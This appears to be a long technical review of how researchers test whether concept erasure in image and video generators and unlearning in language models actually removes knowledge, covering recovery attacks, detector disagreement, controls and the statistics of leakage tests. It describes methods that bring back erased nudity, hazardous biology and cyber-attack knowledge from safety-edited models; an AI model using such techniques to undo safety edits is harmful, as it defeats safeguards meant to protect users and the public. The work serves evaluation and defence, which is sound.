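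Lu and colleagues added a test to the published version of their study in which a small classifier, trained on half-denoised images, guides image generation towards the erased concept. This test revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other tests. They conclude that most existing erasure methods steer the model away from a concept without removing what it has learned about it.

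### The cost to other concepts

The methods that resisted recovery best also did the most damage to the models' ability to generate other concepts. Lu and colleagues had each edited model generate ten pictures of each of the twelve concepts they had not erased from it. The classifier recognised the requested object in 52.2% of pictures after gradient ascent, 52.8% after STEREO and 60.4% after the task vector method. For the other four methods, the figure was between 70.4% and 75.0%.

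Gradient ascent also damages the model's ability to draw other objects, which complicates the claim that it destroys a concept. A model that has become worse at drawing everything will fail recovery tests more often, even if it still contains the erased concept. General damage can't explain most of the result, since the model still drew about half of the other objects recognisably and almost never drew the erased one. But it could explain part of the gap between gradient ascent and gentler methods, and reporting only the recovery rates would make a badly damaged model look like the best.

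### Descriptions in place of names

Erased concepts can sometimes be recovered without an optimiser. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested whether an erased concept returns when a prompt describes it without naming it. Their benchmark covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote short and long descriptions of each. Four people read a sample of 94 descriptions and picked the intended concept from five choices more than 90% of the time.

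Three of the five erasure methods clearly suppressed objects named in the prompt, but Forget-Me-Not and CA barely did. A classifier still found the object in 94.2% of pictures after Forget-Me-Not and in 83.5% after CA.

| Model | Object detected, prompt names it | Object detected, long description |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.3% | 76.8% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% |

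MACE was by far the best at suppressing objects when prompts named them, but UCE did slightly better with long descriptions. The unedited model also draws objects less often from descriptions, so its rate is the right baseline. MACE reduced detections to about 1.5% of that rate with names, but only to 38% with long descriptions. Much of the apparent erasure therefore depended on the prompt using the object's name, though MACE still suppressed more than half of the objects that the unedited model would have drawn from a description.

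The same comparison shows that this test can measure almost no erasure of celebrities, because Stable Diffusion can rarely draw a particular person from a description alone. The unedited model failed to show the right person in 92.5% of pictures from long descriptions, compared with 97.6% after MACE. For artists' styles, the failure rate was 89.1% for the unedited model and 93.1% after MACE.

Wei and colleagues also show that a test on unrelated concepts can understate the damage. After MACE erased an object, the model still drew randomly chosen other objects 91.6% of the time, but objects similar to the erased one only 79.4%. The figures for ESD were 87.8% and 74.6%. The unedited model drew both kinds about equally well, at 94.4% and 94.5%. Erasing bicycles, for example, made the models worse at drawing motorbikes.

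### Detectors that disagree

All these rates depend on the program used to identify what a picture shows, and two reasonable programs can rank the same methods differently. On ordinary prompts, the classifier that Lu and colleagues used detected the erased concept in 0.6% of pictures after gradient ascent, which ranked second best of the seven methods. CLIP ranked gradient ascent last because its pictures had a similarity of 24.3 to the concept's name, compared with 22.4 for UCE and 19.6 for STEREO.

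The CLIP scores and the classifier results may both be accurate, since they measure different things. If gradient ascent replaces the concept with something nearby, as the replacement pictures suggest, the result will have a fairly high CLIP similarity to the concept's name but get a different label from the classifier. UCE's CLIP scores were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 5.2 compared with 2.7. This would fit a model that usually draws something unrelated and occasionally draws the erased concept itself. An artist might care more about images that come close to the erased concept, while a company that must keep one exact object out of its pictures might care more about that object occasionally reappearing.

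CLIP and the classifier also disagree in recovery tests. When the edited models completed pictures after ten steps, the CLIP scores were 27.8 for STEREO and 27.5 for ESD-u, so the two looked equally leaky. But the classifier found the concept in 21.2% of STEREO's pictures and 36.9% of ESD-u's. This may be partly because the CLIP averages include the three artists' styles, while the classifier averages cover only the ten objects. In the noise test, CLIP was used both to choose the picture and to score it, which inflates its score.

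Few studies check detectors against human labels on pictures from edited models. Wei and colleagues compared three detectors this way, using 50 pictures for each combination of four objects and three erasure methods.

| Detector | Accuracy, unedited model | Average accuracy, edited models |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, an object classifier | 97.0% | 67.8% |
| ShareGPT4V, which writes captions | 100.0% | 36.8% |
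| CLIP with a fixed threshold | 96.5% | 50.7% |

A tester who had checked these detectors only on pictures from the unedited model would have trusted all three, but even the best was wrong about a third of the time on pictures from edited models. The accuracies don't separate missed objects from false detections, so they can't be used to correct a detection rate.

Wei and colleagues used ML-Decoder for their own object results, so its errors affect those results. The contrast between names and descriptions is probably more reliable than any single rate, because the same detector was used for both. It would be misleading only if the detector made different kinds of error on the two sets of pictures. This is possible, since a description tends to produce a fuller scene than a name.

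### Seeds that rebuild a picture

An earlier recovery test supplies the starting noise. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) took existing pictures of six erased concepts and ran the edited model's generation process backwards from each, with a caption, to find a starting noise. They then ran the model forwards from that noise and compared the result with the original picture. They tested nine erasure methods, though not every method on every concept.

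The edited models rebuilt the pictures about as well as the unedited one. For churches, the reconstructions from seven edited models differed from the originals by roughly 9 brightness levels out of 255, and a classifier recognised a church in 96% of them, the same figures as for the unedited model. In a further experiment, the researchers found at least ten quite different seeds for each of several pictures, which suggests that blocking individual seeds would not be enough.

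They also asked whether the seeds were ones the model might plausibly start from. A seed z has k = 16,384 entries, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, so its negative log-likelihood is

(k/2) log 2π + ½‖z‖².

The negative log-likelihood of random seeds averages about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The researchers compared this distribution with the values for seeds recovered from pictures of the erased concept and from unrelated pictures. The edited models' seeds for erased concepts were about as likely as the unedited model's, so the researchers concluded that the edited models had not forgotten the concepts.

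A seed can be "likely" under the formula and still almost never turn up in random sampling, because the formula depends only on the vector's length. Sorting the 16,384 numbers of an ordinary random seed from smallest to largest leaves its likelihood unchanged, but nobody would draw a sorted seed by chance. Similarly, a seed of normal length may contain a pattern specific to one church that random sampling would practically never produce. The result shows that such seeds exist but gives little indication of how often a user would come across one.

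It is also hard to tell how much of the church comes from the seed and how much from the model, because the seed has as many numbers as the compressed picture. As one check, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares and shuffled them. The edited model rebuilt the scrambled picture much less accurately than the intact one, with an error of about 45 brightness levels instead of 12. The scrambled picture's seed was also far less likely, scoring about 23,890 compared with 23,050, where higher means less likely. So the method doesn't rebuild every image equally well. But a scrambled picture is unlike anything the model has learned to draw, so the check doesn't show how the method treats an ordinary picture of something the model has never seen.

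### Erased concepts in video

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies similar tests to video generators. It tests three ways of suppressing a concept. NegPrompt tells the model what to avoid, SAFREE changes the model's attention to the prompt during generation, and T2VUnlearning edits the weights. The recovery test, which resembles textual inversion, freezes the model and learns vectors for a few made-up words from videos of the concept that the unedited model generated. A second term in the loss penalises vectors that recover only the concept's usual surroundings, such as grass and leashes instead of a dog.

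An evaluation of ten objects in CogVideoX-2B, a small model, measured how often a classifier's top guess was the right object. It also included human scores for whether the object was recognisable.

| Method | Classifier, before recovery test | Classifier, after | Human score, before | Human score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 56.2% | – | 1.34 | – |
| NegPrompt | 25.0% | 35.0% | 1.22 | 0.84 |
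| SAFREE | 14.5% | 19.5% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.4% | 10.3% | 0.70 | 0.52 |

According to the classifier, the test restored about a third of what NegPrompt had suppressed, an eighth of what SAFREE had suppressed and a seventeenth of what T2VUnlearning had suppressed. Xie and colleagues conclude that methods that intervene more deeply in the model are harder to reverse. Results varied widely between objects. The figure for gas pumps under NegPrompt rose from 21.2% to 59.1%, which accounts for more than a third of that method's average gain, while the figure for garbage trucks under T2VUnlearning stayed at zero.

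The human scores don't support the same account. People found the objects almost as recognisable under NegPrompt as in the unedited model, although the classifier's detection rate had fallen by more than half. After the recovery test, the classifier detected the objects more often under all three methods, but people found them less recognisable under two of the three. The raters agreed only moderately, so the human scores are noisy too. Still, some of the apparent recovery of objects may have occurred because the videos became easier for the classifier, not because the objects came back.

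Results for nudity were more consistent in the larger models, and the human and automatic measures broadly agreed. In CogVideoX-2B, a detector's nudity rate was 56.1% before any erasure. After the recovery test, the rate was back to 56.2% under both NegPrompt and SAFREE, while under T2VUnlearning it rose from 19.6% to 28.9%.

The last result depended heavily on the details of the test. A version of the same search with a different starting point gave 19.4%, and an existing method that searches for ordinary text gave 20.5%. Either result alone would have suggested that almost nothing remained to recover. The extra loss term strengthened the test on three video models but reduced the rate from 27.8% to 20.5% on a fourth.

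Testers must also choose which frames of a video to judge. Xie and colleagues plotted detection frame by frame and found that a suppressed object can disappear and reappear, so a test that checks only a few frames, or averages over all of them, may miss a brief return. In their parachute example, detection under NegPrompt and SAFREE peaked in early and middle frames. Under T2VUnlearning, it stayed flat and close to zero.

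In one case, the test recovered nothing. After T2VUnlearning had erased Donald Trump's face from the larger CogVideoX model, a face-recognition score fell from 0.623 to 0.123, and the recovery test lowered it further, to −0.007. For Barack Obama, the test raised the score slightly, from 0.060 to 0.095. Xie and colleagues say the test failed because too little of the concept remained to guide the search. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that failing to recover a concept doesn't prove it was removed, and the experiments with different starting points give good reason to apply that caution here.

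## Telling whether a recovery test finds a concept or supplies it

A recovery test gives the edited model some help, and that help may contain the concept. Enough further training can teach a model to draw dogs even if it never saw one. A search can also supply the concept without changing the model, because the thousands of numbers it chooses can describe a dog in detail. Probes have the same problem when they learn the task themselves. So a positive result needs a control, just as a negative one does. The tester can run the same test on a model known to lack the concept, or choose help that can't contain it.

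### False positives from inversion without text

Rusanovsky and colleagues' edited models rebuilt pictures of erased concepts from specially chosen seeds, but it was unclear how much of each picture came from the model. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *TINA+* on an untrained network with random weights. Ordinary inversion still found seeds that made the network produce pictures of a face, which a face detector identified as Taylor Swift in 86% of cases.

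Inversion runs the generation process backwards, from a compressed picture z₀ to a seed z_T. Xiang and colleagues use an empty prompt, because an edited model resists the concept's name. Each backward step should satisfy

z_t = a_t · z_{t−1} + b_t · ε(z_t, t),

where ε is the network's noise prediction and a_t and b_t are known constants. Since z_t is on both sides, ordinary inversion uses a shortcut and takes the prediction at z_{t−1} instead. Without a prompt, the errors from this shortcut build up until the seed no longer reproduces the picture well. The researchers' earlier method, TINA, corrects each z_t by gradient descent until the two sides nearly agree.

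Solving the equation more accurately doesn't prevent false positives. Suppose an untrained network always predicts zero noise. Each backward step then satisfies the equation exactly by multiplying the picture by a number slightly below one, so the seed is a faint copy of the picture. Generation scales that copy back up without any contribution from the network.

A faint copy differs from a normal seed in its energy, the sum of its squared entries. When noise gradually replaces a picture in the ordinary way, the expected energy at step t is

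m_t = α_t‖z₀‖² + (1 − α_t)D,

where α_t falls from 1 towards 0 and D is the number of entries, 16,384 for Stable Diffusion. TINA+ adds a penalty whenever the energy falls more than ten standard deviations below this value. For pure noise the standard deviation is about 181, so the penalty starts at an energy of about 14,570. The faint copy would have an energy far below that. TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the backward path, where the calculation is unstable, by mixing the picture with random noise directly.

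| Test on the untrained network | Van Gogh's style detected | Taylor Swift detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA, skipping the first tenth | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 pictures, so 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The penalty acts during the search, so it changes the path the search takes and degrades the false picture. A check after the search could have rejected the false picture, but the picture would still have looked convincing.

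Xiang and colleagues then applied TINA+ to models edited with twelve erasure methods, testing each method only on the kinds of concept it was meant to erase. The table compares TINA+ with UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts. The averages cover eight methods per concept. STEREO has its own columns because it trains a model to resist such searches.

| Erased concept | Prompt search, average | TINA+, average | Prompt search, STEREO | TINA+, STEREO |
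|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5% | 91.7% | 25.4% | 97.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9% | 66.8% | 0% | 46% |
| Church | 49.8% | 89.5% | 10% | 78% |
| Tench (a fish) | 32.3% | 75.0% | 2% | 66% |

The researchers conclude that current methods often cut the link between a word and its pictures but leave the visual knowledge in place. Their control supports part of this, because it shows that the seeds TINA+ finds don't work with just any network. But an untrained network can't draw anything, whereas an edited model still draws most things well. A capable model might use a detailed seed to rebuild a picture of something it had never learned, and the control can't show whether this happens.

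The results for churches give some reason to suspect that TINA+ supplies the concept rather than finding it. The prompt search succeeded 98% of the time against Forget-Me-Not, which had barely suppressed objects in Wei and colleagues' tests, and 4% of the time against Scissorhands. TINA+ scored between 90% and 94% for seven of the eight methods, including both of these. All seven may have left the knowledge of churches equally intact, or the score may depend very little on what a method removed. Running TINA+ on a model trained without images of churches would help to distinguish these explanations.

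The energy penalty is also a weak check, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. Like Rusanovsky and colleagues' likelihood, it depends only on a vector's length.

### Adding a concept's direction to the activations

TINA+ makes a new seed for every picture. Shi and colleagues' method, SAE-Audit, gives an edited model the same help for every prompt and seed, so the help can't store a particular picture.

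The method relies on sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a long list of features. The encoder gives every feature a value, keeps the largest values (32 here) and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Researchers use these networks hoping that single features will correspond to recognisable things, such as fur or wheels.

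SAE-Audit starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. It keeps the pairs for which the original model draws the cat and the edited model doesn't. It then searches 38 places in the network for the three where the original model's activations respond most to the concept. At each of the three, it trains a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations alone, then uses that autoencoder to encode both models' activations.

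This allows a comparison feature by feature. If a feature averages 3.0 higher for cats than for dogs in the original model but only 0.3 higher in the edited one, the edit has removed 90% of the contrast. SAE-Audit scores each feature by multiplying this share by a measure of how consistent the contrast was in the original model, then selects the ten highest-scoring features at each place. It combines their directions, weighted by the original contrasts, into one vector per place. The program adds these vectors to the edited model's activations at every step of generating an image. Shi and colleagues used some scenes to build the vectors, others to choose how strongly to apply them, and a third group for the final test.

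The researchers tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable prompts. The table shows how often a detector found the concept when they added different vectors of matched size, averaged over these 67 combinations.

| What they added to the edited model | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Random features | 0.02 |
| Another concept's features | 0.04 |
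| The plain difference between average activations | 0.20 |
| Features chosen by an adapted earlier method | 0.35 |
| SAE-Audit's features | 0.40 |

The random features show that a disturbance of this size rarely produces the concept by accident. Those features might only damage the picture, so the other concept's features are a stricter check. They show that a meaningful disturbance rarely produces the concept either.

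Shi and colleagues counted a combination as recovered if its success rate was at least 20 percentage points above that for random features and the difference was significant in a paired statistical test. They recovered 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters and logos. These totals are generous because the researchers ran the audit with two rules for choosing places in the network and counted a combination if either rule succeeded on the same test scenes. Alone, one rule succeeded in 22 of the 67 combinations and the other in 37. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory, partly because results on the test scenes had influenced the design.

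Adding sparse features mostly failed to bring back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, but adding the plain difference between average activations succeeded. So the low figure for styles doesn't show that they were erased more thoroughly.

Fresh tests gave weaker results. For cats erased with UCE, the researchers fixed the vectors before generating new pictures. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48, whereas the same combination had scored 76% in the exploratory results. Random features produced none in 48. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, but it is smaller than the researchers' 20-point margin. On a newer image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, they tested the English springer and got 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, which could easily be chance.

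Three people also judged a sample of pictures from a model from which UCE had erased cats. They recognised the cat and both scene details specified in the prompt in 10 of 20 pictures made with SAE-Audit's vectors, compared with 1 of 20 made with random features. The human check matters because the detector sometimes accepted fragments, such as cat fur with no cat, but it covers only one concept and one erasure method.

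None of these controls shows that the edited model supplied the cat. The added vectors come from the original model's response to cats, and Shi and colleagues found that these vectors can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The vectors may restore a signal that the edit weakened, bypass the edited part of the model, or supply the information from which the model builds the cat. The researchers describe the amount of information left after erasure as unresolved.

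The bypass explanation is plausible because five of the six methods changed only the cross-attention layers. If the vectors replace a signal that those layers no longer send, the unchanged layers can still draw the cat, which would mean the edited model kept much of its ability to draw cats. It's hard to confirm this with a model trained without cat images, because a separately trained model would arrange its activations differently and the original model's cat direction would probably not represent cats there.

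### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Researchers can test whether a language model recovers removed knowledge without giving it the answers being tested. Unlearning methods try to remove selected knowledge from a trained model, such as facts that would help someone make a weapon. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on the others.

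They define removal as zero mutual information between the answer, Y, and the weights after unlearning, U(θ), so I(U(θ);Y) = 0. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights of a model that had truly unlearned the date should not differ in any predictable way.

To test for this, they collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all of them, then retrain it on 628 and test it on another 157. Learning when the World Health Organization began wouldn't help the model work out the date of an unrelated event. But if unlearning only taught the model to hide such dates, retraining on some of them may undo the hiding for the rest.

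Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They gave the unlearned model and the original model the same retraining, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 held-out facts by the original model's. When the knowledge came from the models' original training, this recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left other abilities largely intact.

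Because the questions are multiple choice, even a model that only guesses has a recovery rate above zero. If there are four options and the original model scores 70%, guessing gives a recovery rate of 36%. An 88% recovery rate then corresponds to an accuracy of 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. The conclusion still holds after correcting for guessing, but low recovery rates need more careful interpretation.

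Deeb and Roger also taught models randomly generated birthdays, then used unlearning methods to remove them. As a control, they retrained a model that had never learned these birthdays, which scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because they took the best of many settings. Two unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35% on this task. If the taught model knew nearly all the birthdays, the never-taught model would have a similar recovery rate, so these methods may have removed almost everything the test could find. RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on the unwanted topic, still had a high recovery rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts are easier to remove, and warn that tests using them can overstate how well unlearning works.

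Researchers checked the test on a model built to withhold some people's birthdays that it had stored, while still giving others. Unlearning reduced its accuracy on the withheld birthdays to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test could still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because recovering one fact would not help recover the others.

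### Methods that resist retraining

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the held-out-fact test to newer methods. For each kind of fact, the last column of the table gives results for the strongest combination that included their technique, MCU.

| Held-out facts | Original model | RMU, before and after retraining | With MCU, before and after |
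|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0%, 64.3% | 31.7%, 33.7% |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, 49.8% | 22.8%, 26.4% |
| Cyber-attacks | 57.6% | 28.7%, 54.6% | 25.9%, 31.6% |

Their explanation starts from the directions in which a model's representations vary. Unlearning mostly changes the directions with the largest variance, and retraining quickly reverses those changes. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that T steps of retraining reverse in a direction with variance σ² is about

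1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 95% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU therefore makes its changes in the low-variance directions.

This is a reason to expect slow recovery, which isn't the same as removal. By the same formula, a hundred times as many steps would reverse 95% of the change in the low-variance direction too. Xiao and colleagues also argue that training noise would prevent this. Still, a method designed to withstand retraining can do well on the test while information remains. Deeb and Roger had already examined a model that other researchers had made resistant to fine-tuning. After a wide search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

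Other methods have resisted retraining to some extent. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five unlearned topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000, so recovery was low but hadn't clearly stopped. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), accuracy stayed below 40% after five rounds of retraining on similar but different data, while most competing methods reached about 50%. Guessing would give 35%.

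The choice of retraining data can determine the result of a recovery test. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples related to the unlearned material fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples didn't. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), however, 1,000 general instructions restored knowledge in most unlearned models. Format may explain part of the disagreement. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models recovered forgotten facts when retrained on sentences about other people or things in the same format as the forgotten text, but not when retrained on text about the same people or things in a different format. A tester who used only related text in a different format would have concluded that the facts were gone.

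Retraining can also miss information that a probe detects. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model edited to stop producing a memorised secret. During fifty steps of training on background text, the probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.3% for the edited model and below 1.6% for a randomly initialised control. By this test, the edited model seemed to retain no more of the secret than the control, yet a probe still read the secret perfectly from its representations.

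The opposite error is to mistake a general repair for the return of hidden knowledge. An unlearning method can damage a model so badly that it is close to guessing even on general questions, and retraining may then repair its general abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one such model regained 16.5 percentage points on the unlearned questions, but its accuracy on general questions also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%.

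### Reversing erasure in image models

Fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back in image generators too, but many of these tests show the model the concept again. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used two methods to reverse erasure by ESD and UCE. One, DreamBooth, trains the edited model on a few pictures of the concept. The other uses no such pictures and inverts the ESD training objective, so that the model learns to move towards the concept instead of away from it. The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy over ten objects, which was 74.9% for the original model.

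| Erasure method | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. The DreamBooth results are weak evidence for this, because the training pictures contain the concept and there is no comparison with a model that hadn't been trained on it before DreamBooth. Some scores also exceed the original model's. The CLIP score for Caravaggio's style was 0.226 before erasure, 0.099 after it and 0.971 after DreamBooth. If DreamBooth had only restored what the edit hid, the score shouldn't have risen so far above the original, so the example pictures probably account for much of it.

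The reversed training would be more convincing if its targets came only from the edited model. The paper's text describes them as signals within the edited model, but its formula uses the symbol for the model before erasure. If the original model supplied the targets, the edited one may have copied the concept from it.

Fine-tuning a model on unrelated pictures tests for recovery without supplying the erased concept. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reported that erased concepts can return after later fine-tuning, and described an erased car that appeared when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the edited models on four pictures of a dog. In the model edited with ESD, the share of test prompts that produced a gun rose from 2% to 24%. Pictures of a dog can't teach a model what a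 gun looks like, so the guns must have come from information already in the model.

Li and colleagues' own method, SHACE, finds the attention heads (the units that determine which parts of the input to combine) that change least during ordinary fine-tuning. It then erases the concept by changing other parts of the model. After training on the dog, the share of prompts that produced guns rose from zero to 6% with SHACE, and from zero to 34% when the same erasure procedure was used without protecting those heads.

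The choice of test still affects the result. After fine-tuning on the dog pictures, one prompt search's success rate on the ESD model rose from 20% to 51%, while another's fell from 47% to 24%. Someone who used only the second search would have concluded that fine-tuning made the erasure stronger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor comparable methods offer a general guarantee against training on the erased concept itself.

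### Comparison with a model that never saw the concept

If the retraining data contain the concept, the useful measurement is how quickly an edited model learns it compared with a model that had never seen it before retraining.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made this comparison for image generators that had unlearned a class of pictures. A generator of handwritten digits relearned the missing class more slowly than a control model retrained without it, but a generator of faces relearned faster than its control. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the digits were successfully unlearned and that the faces were still encoded. The result for faces is clearer, because a model that simply lacked the digit should learn it about as fast as the control, so slower learning may mean that unlearning had made the model harder to train.

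*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same retraining to unlearned language models and to one trained without the unwanted data. With enough retraining, the knowledge returned under every unlearning method, so the paper compares how quickly the models learn it. With one common training algorithm, no model learned it, including the one that had never seen the data. That result isn't evidence about unlearning, because the retraining was too weak to teach even a new fact.

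The result of the test also depends on what "never saw" means. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares RMU with filtering medical text out of the training data. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the medical words removed needed 13 times as much medical text to learn medicine as the RMU model needed to relearn it. A model trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much. Filtering by document probably leaves medical words scattered through other texts, so this second model may already have known some medicine.

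In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, training directly on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, depending on which part of the model the researchers had edited. The unedited model took two steps. Counts this small can't measure how much of the secret an edited model retains, and they are evidence that it retains any only if a model never trained on the secret needs more steps.

### What each control rules out

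| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The help produces the concept in any network | A trained network could build the concept from the help |
| Random direction | Any disturbance of this size produces the concept | The chosen direction supplies the concept |
| Another concept's direction | Any meaningful disturbance produces the concept | The chosen direction supplies the concept |
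| Held-out facts or unrelated pictures | The retraining data supply the answer | Retraining repairs general damage |
| Model that never saw the concept | The same help works as well without prior knowledge | The two models differ in other ways |

Held-out facts come closest to showing, with reasonable effort, whether a recovery test finds a concept or supplies it, but they need a concept made of many independent parts, such as a list of dates. They don't suit "dog", because retraining a model on spaniels can also teach it a good deal about terriers, and a model that can draw wolves and foxes is already close to drawing a dog. Deeb and Roger note the same limit for skills such as programming.

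The best control for visual concepts is therefore a model trained on the same data without the concept, which takes a lot of compute for a large generator. Researchers could use less compute by teaching an existing generator an invented object, erasing it, and comparing the result with the generator before it learned the object. But if Deeb and Roger are right that recently taught knowledge is easier to remove, this comparison would make an erasure method look more thorough than it is on a concept such as "dog", which the generator learned during its original training.

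## Designing a leakage test and reporting its result

The engineers who removed "dog" from their image generator start by testing their claim that the vectors at a certain layer no longer reveal whether the picture being processed contains a dog. They take 20,000 photographs, half of them with a dog, so chance accuracy is 50%. They add the same amount of noise to each photograph, run the edited model on it with an empty prompt, and record the layer's vector.

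### The attacker's access and effort

Before training any classifiers, the engineers write down what the attacker has. In this test, the attacker has 12,000 labelled vectors from the edited model and one vector for each new photograph. An attacker with ten noisy versions of the same photograph could combine ten guesses, and one who knows how the edit works might be able to undo part of it. A result for one kind of access therefore doesn't carry over to the others.

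This description should also state how much effort went into the attack, because a model that shows no leakage after a few queries may leak after more. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attacked three versions of an image generator, each edited by a different method to stop producing sexual images. The attacks never succeeded with 100 queries, but with 10,000 they succeeded 8% of the time against ESD, 65% against UCE and 60% against TraSCE, and the rates were still rising.

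### Choosing, tuning and scoring the attackers

The engineers use 12,000 photographs to train the attackers, 4,000 to tune them and 4,000 for the final score. They put all photographs of the same dog or scene in the same set, because otherwise an attacker could recognise the scene instead of detecting the dog. Öztürk and colleagues dropped 556 people from their leakage tests because those people's names also appeared in the training data. Shi and colleagues kept whole families of scenes together.

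The attackers should differ in kind, since a pattern that one kind can't learn may be easy for another. A reasonable set is logistic regression, boosted decision trees, a nearest-neighbour vote, a support vector machine and a neural network. Twenty neural networks of slightly different sizes would probably add less. Giving the attackers the vectors in more than one form also helps. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) tested an earlier adversarial method on census records. Attackers of the kind used in that method's training scored 50.00% on the hidden attribute, but an attacker scored 85.18% after simple preprocessing of the vectors.

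The engineers pick the strongest attacker on the tuning photographs and score it once on the final 4,000. If it detects dogs and they change the edit, they need new photographs for the next test, because with enough attempts on the same ones, some version would pass by luck. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds this rule into its method, which tests one candidate on held-out data and returns "No Solution Found" if that candidate fails.

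### How many images a test needs

If an attacker's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy on 200 images, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 57%. An attacker that scores at chance on 200 images may therefore have a true accuracy of 57%. With 4,000 images, the interval is 1.5 points either way.

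To choose n in advance, the engineers decide on the smallest accuracy p they want to detect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level that detects it 80% of the time, they need

n = [(1.645 × ½ + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − ½)]².

| Attacker's true accuracy | Test images needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 15,500 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 60% | 150 |

On 200 images, the same test would detect an attacker with 52% accuracy only 14% of the time. These numbers cover only scoring the trained attacker. The attacker may also need many more training images to learn a faint leak, and every image kept for testing is one fewer for training.

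Accuracy also ignores how confident the attacker is. Öztürk and colleagues prove that for any attacker, the concept's entropy minus the attacker's expected log loss is a lower bound on the leakage. This bound can be much tighter than the one from accuracy. In the earlier case where 12% of pictures reveal the answer outright, 56% accuracy gave a lower bound of only 0.010 bits. An attacker that is certain about those pictures and answers "50%" for the others has a log loss of 0.88 bits, which gives a lower bound of 0.12 bits, the full leakage.

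*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses a classifier's probabilities instead of its accuracy because the probabilities can be used to approximate the likelihood-ratio test. Log loss heavily penalizes overconfident probabilities, so Makonnen and colleagues rescale each classifier's outputs before computing the loss, a step called temperature scaling.

### The best of many attackers

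Suppose the engineers had instead tried 20 attackers on the same 200 images and reported the best score. If all 20 are useless and their errors are independent, the best will still score between 56% and 57% on average. There is also about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of them passes a test at the 5% level.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by 20, which raises the score needed on 200 images from about 56% to 60%. Holm's correction is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses Holm's correction to decide whether a system leaks. Both corrections are stricter than necessary when attackers make similar errors, as attackers trained on the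 same data usually do.

A permutation test avoids this problem. The engineers keep each attacker's guesses for the test images, shuffle the true labels among the images, score all 20 attackers against the shuffled labels and record the best score. They do this 999 times. The results show how high the best of these attackers scores when the labels are unrelated to the vectors. If nine of the 999 shuffles match or beat the real best score, the p-value is (9 + 1)/1,000, or 1%. Images from the same scene aren't independent, so the shuffle has to move their labels together.

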